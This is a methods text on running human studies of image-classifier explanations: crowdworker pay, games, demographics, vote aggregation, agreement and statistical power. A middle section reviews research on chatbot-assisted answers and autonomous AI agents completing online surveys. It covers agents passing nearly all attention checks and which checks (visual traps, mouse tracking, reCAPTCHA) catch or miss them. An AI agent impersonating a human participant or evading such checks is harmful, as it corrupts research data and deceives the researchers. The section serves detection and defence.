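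Better pay may also improve the answers. Douglas and colleagues cite a study of American and Indian MTurk workers in which higher pay led to better data. But lower pay for those studies can't explain MTurk's poor results in the comparisons above, because Kay paid the same on MTurk as on Prolific, and so did Douglas and colleagues.

Researchers also have to decide how to treat participants who fail the checks. On MTurk, workers whose answers were rejected lost the payment and had their approval rate lowered. In *Mechanical Turk is Closing. The Workers Who Built AI Are Still Here*, Kauffman (2026), who worked on MTurk and later organised with the workers' group Turkopticon, lists mass rejections of completed work among the platform's problems. Careful people sometimes fail a check, so it is fairer to pay everyone who finishes and leave doubtful answers out of the analysis. Researchers should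 budget for this from the start.

Universities usually require an ethics committee to review studies of people. A committee approved Colin and colleagues' protocol, and their participants gave informed consent. Like study participants, annotators can be underpaid or lose their earnings, although annotation can seem to fall outside ethics review because the data describe photographs rather than the annotators.

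### Games that collect judgements

People may also take part because the task is enjoyable. *Getting Playful with Explainable AI* (2020) proposed a game in which players select and interpret explanations of an image classifier. In *Eye into AI*, Morrison, Jain and colleagues (2023) built such a game and tested it with 50 players.

In one round, the player sees a photograph and ten explanations of the classifier's label for it. With GradCAM or LIME, these are the five pieces of the photograph that the method ranks as most important and the five it ranks as least important. The player picks the four explanations that would best help someone else guess the label. Players chose from the top five 86% of the time with GradCAM, 69% with LIME and 59% with synthetic feature visualisations, compared with the 50% expected from random picks.

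In the other rounds, the player sees one explanation, guesses the label, and gets another every ten seconds, up to four. Faster correct answers earn more points, so a player who wants to win has to pay attention. Players also did a round with random explanations. For GradCAM, the researchers made these by laying one photograph's map over a different photograph, such as a bell pepper's map over a parrot.

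With the first GradCAM piece alone, 54% of players guessed correctly, compared with 8% for its random version. For LIME, the figures were 36% and 6%. The random versions control for GradCAM's tendency to reveal connected areas. Their borrowed maps also reveal connected areas, so that tendency alone doesn't explain the players' success.

These scores measure how well people recognise an object from a fragment, not how well they understand the classifier. The researchers used only photographs that showed a single, obvious object and that the classifier had labelled correctly, so a map that uncovers the parrot's head will score well even if the classifier relied on the branch. Photographs that the classifier had mislabelled would make a better test, because players could not win just by recognising the object.

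Morrison and colleagues argue that games can attract many people without paying them. They recruited their own players through Prolific and paid them $1.60 each, plus a $1 bonus for the top half. The study shows that paid players produce usable judgements, but it doesn't test whether people would play for free.

### Whom the participants represent

The demographics of crowdworkers vary between platforms. In Douglas and colleagues' samples, 63% of the MTurk workers were men and 82% reported at least a four-year degree, while 68% of the Prolific workers were women and 51% reported such a degree. Demographics can also change quickly. Cohen and colleagues report that in July 2021 a blogger whose audience was mostly young women recommended Prolific as a way to make money, which distorted its participant pool. They also describe a broad comparison of platforms in which Prolific and CloudResearch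 had better data, but Lucid's participants were more representative.

For many tests of explanations, expertise probably matters more than age or gender. Two kinds of expertise are relevant, and a study may need only one.

Knowing how neural networks work made no clear difference when Borowski and colleagues asked small groups to recognise features, a task that requires no technical knowledge. But engineers might well do better than lay people at finding a fault in a classifier, because they know what kinds of fault to expect.

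Radiologists know how to read medical scans, a skill lay people can't learn from a few training examples. A study that claims explanations help doctors needs doctors as participants, even if the researcher can afford only 20.

Crowdworkers can still help in such a project by testing whether the instructions make sense or whether people can read the maps. If lay people can't tell which area a map marks, the researcher can fix the display before asking for a doctor's time. But success with lay people wouldn't show that the maps help doctors, who already know where to look and may learn nothing from them.

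## Detecting answers produced by language models

Colin and colleagues asked people to study photographs that activate a feature and describe it in a few words. A participant who finds this tedious can upload the photographs to a chatbot and paste in its answer. The answer may well be accurate, but the researchers would wrongly count it as evidence that people understand the feature. It shows only that one model can describe what activates a feature in another.

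Catch trials identify people who haven't looked at the picture, but they don't prevent workers from using a vision-language model, which can easily tell a bicycle from a bird.

### What a chatbot's answers do to a result

If a language model supplies a share a of the answers, then

observed score = (1 − a) · h + a · m

where h is the score of people working alone and m is the model's score. Careless answers pull a score towards chance, but a chatbot's answers pull it towards m, which may be much higher.

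Suppose people predict a classifier's labels correctly 60% of the time, with or without saliency maps, and a chatbot is right 90% of the time. Suppose also that the maps are confusing, so 20% of the answers in the group with maps come from a chatbot, compared with 5% in the other group. The observed accuracy is then 66% with maps and 61.5% without. The maps appear to improve people's predictions by 4.5 points, but the difference comes entirely from greater chatbot use.

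The problem is worst when the model under study is a language model. If some of the MTurk workers who judged GPT-4's explanations in Chen and colleagues' study passed the questions to GPT-4, the score partly measures how GPT-4 interprets its own explanations. The study's qualification test is unlikely to have kept those workers out.

Chatbots also make people seem to agree. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) compared free-text answers by meaning and found an average similarity of 0.54 among suspected chatbot users and 0.35 among everyone else. This could mislead a researcher who treats agreement between descriptions as a sign that a feature is clear.

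Workers' use of language models harms annotation less, because the correct label is the same whoever supplies it. But workers who use a vision-language model can't independently check methods that rely on a similar model, such as those that pick concepts with SigLIP.

### How often people ask a chatbot

In *Reply to Westwood*, Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) distinguish three situations that are often mixed up in warnings about AI in surveys. A person may use a chatbot for some of their answers. A person may give a software agent the link to a study and let it complete the whole study. An agent may also run its own account on a platform and complete studies with no human involvement. There is much more evidence about the first situation than the other two.

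Veselovsky et al. (2023) had 44 MTurk workers summarise passages of text. They estimated from keystroke records and a classifier of machine-written text that 33% to 46% of the workers had used a language model. The sample was small and chatbots summarise well, so the estimate is weak evidence about other tasks. Zulkey (2024) reported that a third of online survey takers said they had used tools like ChatGPT to answer questions.

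*Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (2025) reports signs of chatbot use in up to 45% of submissions to one laboratory's studies. Xu and Malkin treat this figure as an upper bound because it is based on copying and pasting, which people also do for other reasons. The same work cites a later result from Veselovsky's team, in which up to 24% of workers used a language model after the researchers explicitly asked them not to.

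Estimates for Prolific from the summer of 2025 are lower. In *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences*, Asher and colleagues (2026) examined the keystrokes of 928 participants and flagged those who had pasted text or typed too few characters for the length of their answer. About 9% had submitted answers they could not have typed themselves. These participants scored up to 1.5 standard deviations higher than the rest, so a researcher who looked only for poor answers would have kept them.

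*Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, June 2026) reports a survey of 155 researchers, mostly in language technology. Of the 100 who had collected free-text answers from crowds, 44 had noticed answers written by language models. This does not show what share of answers came from models, and the other 56 researchers may have received none or missed them. Of the 44, 28 named unusually fast completion as a warning sign. Xu and Malkin found no support for that. Their suspected chatbot users took longer, with a median of about ten minutes compared with about six for other participants, though the difference was not statistically significant.

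Xu and Malkin's paper followed in July. They ran the same five-minute survey about drones on Prolific and MTurk in the summer of 2025, and flagged participants who admitted using a chatbot or whose copying and pasting suggested it. They flagged 8% of 50 people on Prolific and 83.7% of 49 on MTurk. The Prolific figure represents only four people, so the true rate there could be anywhere from about 2% to 19%, but the difference between the platforms is much less uncertain. Two fifths of the MTurk participants also had closely related internet addresses, a possible sign of coordinated accounts.

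The largest study, *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, October 2026), used workers' ChatGPT histories rather than inferring chatbot use from typing. It matched the histories of 408 Prolific workers who used ChatGPT at least weekly, by time, to 712,930 submissions made between December 2022 and February 2026. A language model then judged whether ChatGPT had contributed to an answer.

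Of these workers, 68% had used ChatGPT on at least one study, but it contributed to only 1.0% of submissions (95% confidence interval 0.7% to 1.3%). This share did not detectably rise over the period. 21 workers accounted for 64% of the assisted submissions, and without them the rate falls to 0.4%.

The 1% estimate could be too high or too low. The researchers looked only at regular ChatGPT users, which probably raises it, but they could not see use of other chatbots, which three quarters of these workers used more than once a month. The workers had also volunteered their histories. Even so, the estimate is compatible with the 8% and 9% found in the smaller studies, because it averages over more than 127,000 studies of every kind, while the smaller ones asked for written answers, which people are more likely to produce with a chatbot. Descriptions of neurons are also written answers, so the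 rate for them is likely to be closer to that in the smaller studies.

Researchers approved 99.6% of the AI-assisted submissions for payment, about the same rate as for the rest. They approved all 60 submissions whose ChatGPT history showed that the study had prohibited AI. Sehgal and colleagues conclude that workers have little financial reason to obey such rules. But many researchers pay everyone who finishes and exclude doubtful answers later, so approval doesn't show that they failed to notice the AI use or that they kept the data.

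### What agents can do, and how often they turn up

*The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (Westwood, 2025) presents an agent that completed surveys by itself and passed 99.8% of 6,000 trials of standard attention checks, so passing such checks does not prove that a participant is a person.

Rothschild and colleagues reply that completing a survey is much easier than remaining undetected on a platform, where an agent would need a credible account history and would have to pass checks that compare its behaviour across many studies. They also object that Westwood withheld his code. One of the five works for Prolific and another used to advise it, and the journal that had published Westwood's paper rejected their reply. Their main point doesn't depend on trusting them, because Westwood tested what an agent can do, and only counts from real samples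 can show how many agents there are.

Two studies from 2026 estimated how many online survey respondents were AI agents and got very different numbers. *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*, led by Andrew Gordon of Prolific, tested 5,200 respondents from ten platforms. It flagged 11% to 16% of those on MTurk and at most 1% on every other platform. The flagged answers were poor and resembled those of older scripted bots more than those of language models. *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* found that between 6% and 41% of participants failed its tests, depending on the platform, compared with 2.4% of people tested in person.

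A failed test is not the same as an agent. If a test catches a share t of agents and wrongly flags a share f of people, then

share of agents = (share failing − f) / (t − f)

On the best platform in the second study, 6% of participants failed. If f, the share of people who fail by accident, is 2.4% and the test catches every agent, about 3.7% of the participants were agents. But people at home probably pay less attention than people in a laboratory, and if 6% of them fail by accident, the same result implies no agents. Accidents can hardly explain the 41% failure rate on another platform, unless its participants were extremely careless.

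The count by Gordon's team has the opposite weakness, because its check would miss agents it can't recognise and count them as people. False alarms can make up at most 1% of a sample, since the check flags no more than that. The check is Prolific's own product, and according to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*, Prolific also funded the study. Westwood told the site that outsiders can't verify the results because they don't have access to the check. The low figures are good evidence that agents like those Prolific tested are rare, but weaker evidence about other agents.

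The number of agents answering surveys may not stay low, because the cost of running them looks like a weak deterrent, even when surveys pay little. Rilla, Nussberger and colleagues (2026), in *Cheap, open agents make LLM pollution harder to mitigate*, ran nine agents through one survey and found that three had no usage fees, while most of the others cost 60 cents or less per survey. The researchers don't claim that this makes fraud profitable at scale.

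### Which tasks are most exposed

Lin (2026), in *Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research*, ranks text-heavy tasks as the most exposed to AI contamination, and sessions with supervision or verified identities as less exposed. The tasks used to study deep networks differ in the same way.

| Task | Example | Evidence of exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Free text | Describing a feature | 8% to 9% of participants in two Prolific studies |
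| Ratings and choices | Rating an explanation, or picking one of two photographs | Part of 53% of the assisted submissions on Prolific |
| Clicks on a picture | Marking where a feature is | No measured rate, but agents can process the same screen as people |
| Timed trials | Pressing a key as fast as possible | Agents have completed such tasks in demonstrations, with no sound evidence of them in real samples |

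The second row should worry researchers who avoid free text to guard against chatbot answers, because a rating leaves no writing style to examine and Prolific's detector of chatbot use covers only open-ended questions. However, the 53% doesn't measure how often workers use chatbots for ratings and choices, since these formats are also very common among unassisted submissions. For a forced choice between photographs, a worker would have to send new pictures to the chatbot on every trial. This takes longer than clicking, which probably discourages people, although it wouldn't discourage an AI agent.

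Speed requirements don't keep AI agents out of online studies, and unusual reaction times don't prove that one took part. Van der Stigchel, Strauch and colleagues (2026), in *Will online behavioral research follow the fate of online survey research?*, suspected from the pattern of reaction times that bots had entered one of their Prolific samples. Chetverikov compared the data with a similar task done offline and replied, in *Online behavioral studies are safe for now*, that unusual reaction times don't imply bots. Van der Stigchel's team conceded this in *Online behavioral studies are vulnerable to agentic AI*, but showed bots, created by prompting alone, completing three typical experiments. *An AI agent can complete the Attention Network Test* describes an agent that completed a standard reaction-time test with human-like behaviour.

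### How well the checks work

A check has a hit rate, the share of agents it catches, and a false-alarm rate, the share of people it wrongly flags. *Authenticity checks* (Gordon, 2026) reports both rates for seven checks that Prolific tried on 125 people and on 125 runs by five agents. *Detecting Vision-Enabled AI Respondents in Behavioral Research Through Cognitive Traps* (Affonso) tests visual questions that models tend to get wrong, using 1,007 presumed humans and 526 agents.

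| Check | Hit rate (Gordon) | False-alarm rate (Gordon) | Results elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard attention checks | 32% | 14% | 2.3% hits (Affonso) |
| Pairs of questions that should get consistent answers | 30% | 15% | – |
| Questions people shouldn't be able to answer | 47% | 31% | – |
| Visual traps | 100% | 29% | 97.1% hits, 4.1% false alarms (Affonso) |
| Mouse tracking | 94% | 4% | – |
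| reCAPTCHA, an automatic score of how human a visitor seems | 96% | 7% | 34% hits (Rilla and colleagues) |
| Prolific's check for agents | 100% | 0% | – |

The first row confirms that attention checks are nearly useless for detecting agents. The traps catch almost every agent in both tests, but their false-alarm rate ranges from 4% to 29%, perhaps because the two teams used different questions. It would therefore help to try new trap questions on people before using them. Rilla and colleagues also included a question based on a visual illusion, but it caught their agents in only 14% of runs.

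The gap between the two reCAPTCHA results has two likely causes. Prolific flagged anyone who scored below 0.9 out of 1, while Rilla and colleagues flagged only scores of 0.5 or lower. The agents also differed. Two of the nine failed reCAPTCHA every time and three never did, so the average detection rate depends heavily on which agents are tested. No single check reliably caught all nine. The agents' free-text answers differed from people's much more than their timing or ratings did, which is a reason to include at least one open question in a study that otherwise consists of clicks.

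Prolific got this perfect score in a test of its own product. The product wrongly flagged none of the 125 people, but its true false-alarm rate could still be nearly 3%. The 125 agent runs came from only five agents, each run 25 times.

When agents are rare, even a good check flags more people than agents. In a study with 400 participants, four of them agents, reCAPTCHA at Gordon's rates would catch all four agents but also flag about 28 people. A researcher who rejected everyone it flagged would wrongly reject about seven people for each agent. This is another reason to pay everyone and to report the result both with and without the flagged answers.

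Checks for agents also miss people who ask a chatbot and then click or type the answer themselves. Prolific has a separate check for these cases, based on copying, switching between browser tabs and similar behaviour. Gordon gives its false-alarm rate as 0.6% and its precision, the share of flagged answers that really involved AI, as 98.7%. In a sample where only 1% of answers are assisted, precision would fall to about 63% even if the check caught all of them, because it would also wrongly flag about six unassisted answers for every ten assisted ones.

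Researchers can record behaviour such as tab switching themselves, but simple rules based on it do badly. Xu and Malkin tried flagging anyone who switched tabs at least as many times as the survey had open questions. This rule agreed with their main method for 79.9% of participants, but flagging nobody would have agreed for 77%. The main method's own error rate is unknown, because they could not check who had really used a chatbot. Two human raters thought that 11 of the 46 people flagged by the main method had written their own answers.

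Attempts to prevent AI use have also had mixed results. Xu and Malkin asked 50 people on Prolific not to use AI and flagged none of them, compared with four of 50 who weren't asked, but chance could explain the difference. On MTurk, they blocked copying and pasting for 51 people. At least 27.5% may still have used a chatbot, far fewer than the 83.7% flagged without the block, but 29.4% gave useless answers, such as "yes" to an open question. Sehgal and colleagues suggest that platforms track workers across studies. This makes sense if a few people produce most of the AI-assisted answers, but a researcher running one study can't do it.

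A researcher can give the same task to several vision-language models and score their answers. If the models do no better than chance, they can't have produced a high score among participants. If they do well, the formula at the start of this section can be used to estimate their effect on the participants' score. Suppose participants score 80%, models score 85%, and 9% of the answers are assisted, as in Asher and colleagues' samples. People working alone would then have scored 79.5%, which leaves the conclusion unchanged. At the rate Xu and Malkin found on MTurk, the same calculation gives 54%, barely better than guessing between two photographs.

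## Combining noisy answers and choosing the sample size

Careful people also make mistakes. In the pilot by Oikarinen and colleagues, nine MTurk workers labelled each photograph, and their error rate was about 13% even though the concepts were clear. For a rare concept, errors at that rate can outnumber correct detections many times over.

### Rare concepts and false detections

Suppose 10 of 1,000 photographs show a lizard, and workers mislabel 13% of photographs whether or not there is a lizard in them. One worker per photograph will find about 9 of the 10 lizards, but will also report lizards in 129 of the other 990 photographs. If three workers label each photograph and the majority decides, there will still be about 46 false detections.

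The last column of the table gives the correlation score of a perfect description, one whose neuron is active on exactly the ten lizard photographs. Without label noise, this score would be 1.

| Workers per photograph | Lizards found (of 10) | False detections | Score of a perfect description |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.7 | 129 | 0.21 |
| 3 | 9.5 | 46 | 0.39 |
| 5 | 9.8 | 18 | 0.59 |
| 9 | 10.0 | 3 | 0.88 |

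The 13% error rate combines false detections with misses, so it doesn't show how often workers see a lizard that isn't there. When people have to click on every picture that contains something, they probably miss it more often than they click on a wrong picture, in which case there would be fewer false detections than in the table. Some of the 13% may also be errors in the answer key. ImageNet gives each photograph a single label, so a worker who notices a lizard in a photograph labelled "cactus" counts as wrong.

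Ordinary error bars don't include this kind of error. In an example from eBay's *A Surprising Pitfall of Human Judgement and How to Correct It*, the true value is 0.70, but the judges' answers give an estimate of 0.64 with error bars from 0.61 to 0.67. More answers would only narrow the error bars around the wrong number. If the error rate e is known and is the same in both directions, a researcher can correct the estimate:

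true share = (observed share − e) / (1 − 2e)

When a concept is rare, a small mistake in the estimated error rate can greatly distort the corrected share. In the lizard example, single workers say "yes" to 13.7% of the photographs, and the formula recovers the true share of 1%. If the researcher had estimated the error rate at 12% instead of 13%, the formula would have given 2.3%.

### Combining votes with a prior

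A majority vote ignores how rare the concept is. Bayes' rule takes this into account by starting from the prior probability that a photograph shows the concept. The rule is simplest in terms of odds, the probability that the concept is present divided by the probability that it is absent:

odds after the votes = odds before × ((1 − e) / e)^(yes votes − no votes)

With an error rate of 13%, each "yes" multiplies the odds by 0.87 / 0.13, or about 6.7, and each "no" divides them by the same amount, so a "yes" and a "no" cancel out. A prior of 1% means odds of 1 to 99. Two "yes" votes raise them to about 45 to 99, a probability of 31%, and three raise the probability to 75%.

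The 1% prior that Oikarinen and colleagues used is reasonable for a photograph drawn at random from the whole image set, but too low for one that importance sampling selected because it probably shows the concept. If half of the selected photographs show a ground beetle, the prior for a typical one is 50%, and two "yes" votes raise the probability to 98% instead of 31%.

A low prior is still useful for the other photographs in such a sample, because each represents many unlabeled ones. In the earlier example of 90 draws, half of them from the beetle photographs, one false detection among the other 45 would raise the estimated share of beetle photographs from 0.1% to 2.3%. With a 1% prior and two workers, one mistaken "yes" has almost no effect unless the second worker makes the same mistake.

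When Oikarinen and colleagues gave every photograph in the pilot the same prior, changing it from 1% had little effect on the error of the estimated correlations. They suggest the reason is that a correlation doesn't change when all the labels are scaled up or down together. The prior matters much more for estimating how many photographs show a beetle.

With the same prior for every photograph, the Bayesian method was only about as accurate as a majority vote. When the prior for each photograph came from SigLIP, the method reached the same accuracy with about a fifth of the ratings. These priors could range from 0.1% to 99.9%. If SigLIP puts the probability of a beetle at 99.9% and two workers both say there is none, the method still gives a probability of 96%. Four workers would have to say "no" to bring it below half. When SigLIP is that confident, it essentially determines the final label.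 The saving in ratings may be smaller for concepts that SigLIP recognises less well than the ImageNet categories in the pilot.

### Estimating each worker's error rates

The formula above uses one error rate for everybody. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) shows how to estimate a separate set of error rates for each person, even when nobody knows the right answers. Dawid and Skene developed the method for patient records, where several doctors may record different answers from the same patient.

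The method needs several people to label the same items. It can start by treating the majority vote as the truth and estimating each worker's error rate from how often they disagree with it. It then recalculates the probability of each label, giving more weight to workers who seem accurate, and uses those probabilities to update the error rates. These two steps repeat until the estimates stop changing.

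Passonneau and Carpenter, in *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation*, give an example in which the result overturns the majority. Suppose 20% of photographs show blue feathers, and three workers have these error rates:

| Worker | Says "yes" when feathers are present | Says "yes" when they are absent | Vote on this photograph |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 75% | 40% | Yes |
| B | 65% | 30% | Yes |
| C | 90% | 20% | No |

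The numbers are theirs, but blue feathers replace their unnamed categories. If blue feathers are present, the probability of these votes is 0.75 × 0.65 × 0.10, and multiplying by the 20% prior gives 0.00975. If they are absent, it is 0.40 × 0.30 × 0.80, and multiplying by 80% gives 0.0768. The probability that the photograph shows blue feathers is therefore 0.00975 / (0.00975 + 0.0768), or 11%, although two of three workers said "yes".

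A worker who says "yes" 90% of the time whatever the photograph shows has no effect on the result. A worker who is biased but attentive still contributes, because the method adjusts for the bias. The method fails if most workers are usually wrong, since it would treat their wrong answers as correct.

Each worker also has to label enough items. If someone gets 12 of 15 photographs right, their true accuracy could be anywhere from about 55% to 93%. A worker who labels only one page of 15 photographs, as in Oikarinen and colleagues' task, provides too little data to estimate two error rates. With ten categories, there are 90 error rates per worker. *Error Rate Bounds and Iterative Weighted Majority Voting for Crowdsourcing* (2014) notes that the full method often overfits small datasets and describes simpler versions, including one with a single error rate per worker.

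### Errors that workers share

Both methods assume that workers make mistakes independently, but people often make the same mistake because some pictures are harder than others. If a photograph shows a black beetle that only a specialist could tell from a ground beetle, nine workers may all say "yes". With a 1% prior and a 13% error rate, the Bayesian formula then gives this wrong answer a probability above 99.99%.

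Han, Adıgüzel and Carpenter (2024), in *Crowdsourcing with Difficulty*, tested whether Dawid and Skene's method fits real labels. They used about 4,000 dental X-rays that the same five dentists had checked for early decay. They fitted 18 statistical models, generated artificial labels from each and ran two checks of whether these resembled the dentists' labels. Dawid and Skene's model failed. The researchers say that three models passed, all of which let some X-rays be harder than others, but only the simplest of the three passed both checks at the usual 5% threshold. Dawid and Skene's model also predicted too many evenly split votes when nearly 200 MTurk workers judged pairs of sentences. The workers agreed with one another more often than they would have if their errors were independent.

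These tests measure how well a model reproduces the pattern of votes. Neither test compared the labels with known answers, so we can't tell from them how many more labels the model gets right. They are still a good reason to distrust the very high probabilities that Dawid and Skene's method can produce.

The cost of shared errors can be put in numbers. If any two workers' errors have a correlation of r, then N workers are worth

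effective number = N / (1 + (N − 1) · r)

independent ones. This follows from the variance formula in *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026). With a correlation of 0.2, nine workers are worth about 3.5, and no number of workers is worth more than five.

Workers who look up an unfamiliar term and find the same misleading picture will make the same error. *Max-MIG* (2019) describes a similar case, in which junior experts make highly correlated mistakes because the same senior expert advised them. Methods that assume independent mistakes then give biased results. *Max-MIG* proposes a method that allows some shared mistakes but requires training a classifier on the images together with the labels.

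Chatbots make this problem worse, even when workers use different ones. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 language models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked at random among the wrong answers. More accurate models shared more of their errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of questions correctly, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

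*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between three models' errors in forecasting, and cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for people. By the formula above, three such models are equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters, and three people with a correlation of 0.2 are equivalent to about 2.1. However, the figures for people come from different forecasts. An unlikely event also makes every sensible forecaster wrong in the same direction, which doesn't happen with labels for photographs, so models' errors may be less correlated when they label photographs.

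### What agreement statistics measure

Researchers who don't know the right answers often report how much the workers agree. The plain percentage of agreement is misleading for rare concepts. In Artstein's example, two annotators each mark 1% of the words in a text, never the same ones, and still agree on 98% of the words.

Krippendorff's alpha corrects for agreement that would occur by chance. Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, defines it as

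α = 1 − D_o / D_e

where D_o is the disagreement observed between answers about the same item, and D_e is the disagreement expected if the answers were shuffled among the items. Perfect agreement gives 1, and agreement no better than chance gives 0. For ratings on a scale, disagreement can be the squared difference between two answers, as in the software package *krippendorffsalpha*. A rating of 1 against a rating of 5 then counts 16 times as much as 3 against 4.

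Alpha depends on both how common the concept is and how accurate the workers are. Two workers with an error rate of 13% disagree on 22.6% of photographs, however common the concept is. If half of the photographs show it, shuffled answers would disagree 50% of the time, so alpha is 0.55. If 1% of them show it, shuffled answers would disagree only 23.7% of the time, so alpha falls to 0.05. A researcher who discarded data with a low alpha would therefore throw out rare concepts, even though the workers were as careful with them as with common ones.

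High agreement doesn't guarantee accuracy either. Passonneau and Carpenter point out that two annotators who always give the wrong answer to a yes-or-no question agree perfectly. They also describe a dataset in which annotators all tended to overlook the same hard-to-identify names. Participants in the study of reasoning texts described earlier similarly shared misreadings.

Low agreement may mean that the workers were careless or that the feature is ambiguous. Passonneau and Carpenter applied Dawid and Skene's method to crowdworkers' judgements of what 45 English words meant in different sentences, with up to 25 workers per sentence. The method gave most labels a high probability of being correct, even for words on which trained annotators had agreed poorly. This suggests that low agreement needn't make a dataset useless, but the method assumes independent errors, so these probabilities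 may be too high.

Confidence ratings can help explain low agreement. Colin and colleagues interpret low agreement with low confidence as a sign that a feature is ambiguous, and high confidence in a description that fits the images poorly as a sign that people have misunderstood the feature. Researchers can also look at which pictures workers disagree about. Careless workers disagree about easy and hard pictures alike, but a dispute over whether "bird" includes paintings of birds affects only the paintings.

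### Many answers from one person

Answers from one person also tend to be alike, because some participants pay more attention than others and some discover a shortcut and use it throughout. In the control experiment for ViT-B/32, which used uninformative images, 46 people did 40 trials each and were right 53.6% of the time. Colin and colleagues used a binomial test, which treats the 1,840 answers as if they came from 1,840 different people. That gives a 95% interval from 51.3% to 55.9%, which excludes the 50% expected from guessing.

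The formula for shared errors applies here too. If each person gives m answers and any two of them have a correlation of r, then

effective sample = (number of answers) / (1 + (m − 1) · r)

The paper doesn't report r. If it is 0.05, the denominator is 2.95, and the 1,840 answers are worth about 624 independent ones. The interval then runs from 49.7% to 57.5% and no longer excludes chance. With the same correlation, the interval for ResNet-50 runs from 56.7% to 63.3%, which still excludes chance by a wide margin.

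A correlation of 0.05 means that people's underlying success rates have a standard deviation of about 11 percentage points, which may be too much for a task in which most people can only guess. If instead 18% of the participants used the elimination shortcut and were right 70% of the time, while the others guessed, the average would still be 53.6%, but the correlation would be about 0.024 and the interval would start at 50.4%. The evidence that people beat chance on ViT-B/32 is therefore borderline, and the researchers could resolve this by calculating the correlation from their data.

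The simplest remedy is to calculate one score per person and analyse the 46 scores. However, answers about the same feature are also alike, because some features are easy for everyone. A mixed-effects model handles both kinds of similarity. For a study that compares people with and without explanations, it could be

log(p / (1 − p)) = a + b · x + u + v

where p is the probability of a correct answer and x is 1 for people who saw explanations and 0 for the others. The number u is how much better or worse this person does than average, and v is how much easier or harder this feature is. The model estimates how widely u and v vary, and the uncertainty in b, the effect of the explanations, takes this variation into account. In the control experiment there is no x, and the question is whether a is above 0, which corresponds to 50%.

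If the same people answer questions both with and without explanations, the model should also let the effect b differ from person to person. Otherwise the average effect can look more certain than it is.

### Choosing the number of people, features and repeats

Researchers with a fixed budget can recruit more people or give each person more trials. The table shows three ways to collect 1,840 answers, assuming a correlation of 0.05 and a score of 53.6%.

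| People | Trials each | Effective sample | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 46 | 40 | 624 | ± 3.9 points |
| 92 | 20 | 944 | ± 3.2 points |
| 184 | 10 | 1,269 | ± 2.7 points |

Recruiting more people makes the result more precise, but everyone has to read the instructions and do the practice trials, so 184 people cost more than 46. Adding trials for the same people soon stops helping, because with this correlation one person's answers can never give more precision than 20 independent answers, however many trials they do.

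Researchers must also choose between testing more features and collecting more answers about each one. Colin and colleagues ran a pilot on 80 neurons from DINOv2 and simulated smaller studies by resampling the answers. When they kept all the answers for only 30 neurons, the standard deviation of the model's score was 0.014. When they kept all 80 neurons but only three trials with one image for each, it was 0.028. They concluded that the number of features matters more than the number of repeats, and designed the main study accordingly.

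The pilot only weakly supports that conclusion. Dropping 50 of the neurons did less harm than dropping most of the answers about each neuron, which, if anything, favors collecting repeated answers. The simulated studies also used different numbers of answers. Subsets of 60 neurons came very close to the full result, with a standard deviation of 0.006, but partly because each subset contained three quarters of the neurons in the full set.

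There is a better argument for testing more features, which Colin and colleagues also make. A model has thousands of features, and repeated answers about 80 of them reveal nothing about the rest. If the researchers test F features with R answers each, the variance of the model's average score is

(variance between features) / F + (variance between answers about one feature) / (F · R)

With a fixed total number of answers, testing more features reduces the variance that comes from differences between features, while the variance from noise in the answers stays the same. Suppose the standard deviation is 0.10 between features and 0.30 between answers about the same feature. With 800 answers, testing 80 features ten times each gives a standard error of 0.015, while testing 800 features once each gives 0.011.

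Claims about individual features require repeated answers for each feature. A single answer can't show that a particular feature is hard to understand, and measuring agreement requires at least two descriptions. For the agreement scores, Colin and colleagues therefore used fewer features, about 300 per model, and collected roughly three descriptions of each.

Annotation involves a similar choice between labelling more photographs and getting more votes on each. For most budgets in the pilot by Oikarinen and colleagues, correlations were most accurate with two workers per photograph under the uniform prior and one under the SigLIP prior. These are fewer votes than the table of lizards seems to support. The team chose two workers per photograph and 90 photographs so that the method would work well with either prior.

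### Statistical power

A study's power is the probability that it detects an effect that really exists. Researchers often aim for 80%. To compare two groups at the usual 5% significance level, the number of independent answers they need in each group is about

n = 7.85 × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the accuracies they expect in the two groups. If saliency maps raise accuracy from 60% to 70%, n is about 353. If each person answers 20 questions and the correlation is 0.05, the researchers need nearly twice as many answers, which means 35 people per group. To detect a gain of only five points, they need 144 people per group.

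The study of wolves, leaves and foxes had about 30 people per group, who each made 21 predictions. Under the same assumptions, it had about a 75% chance of detecting a ten-point gain on the foxes and only a 25% chance of detecting a five-point gain. It is good evidence that no method helped with the foxes as much as GradCAM helped with the wolves, but some method could still have helped a little.

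Careless answers reduce power further because they shrink the observed gain. If a quarter of the answers are guesses, the researchers need nearly 80% more participants.

Extra participants can't make up for a shortage of whatever the claim is about, such as the six models that Colin and colleagues compared.

### Deciding on the analysis in advance

Researchers should choose the analysis before they see the results, for the same reason they should choose the screening rules in advance. They can combine the votes with an average, a majority vote or a Bayesian formula, set the prior to 1% or take it from SigLIP, and count either answers or people in the test. Oikarinen and colleagues published the results for both priors, so readers can see how much the choice of prior affects them.

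Researchers should also fix the number of participants before collecting data, because checking the result after every batch and stopping once it is significant makes false positives more likely. If an explanation has no effect and researchers test at the 5% level after each of five equal batches, they have about a 14% chance of finding a significant effect at least once. Researchers who want to stop early can use a stricter threshold at each check, as long as they choose the thresholds beforehand.

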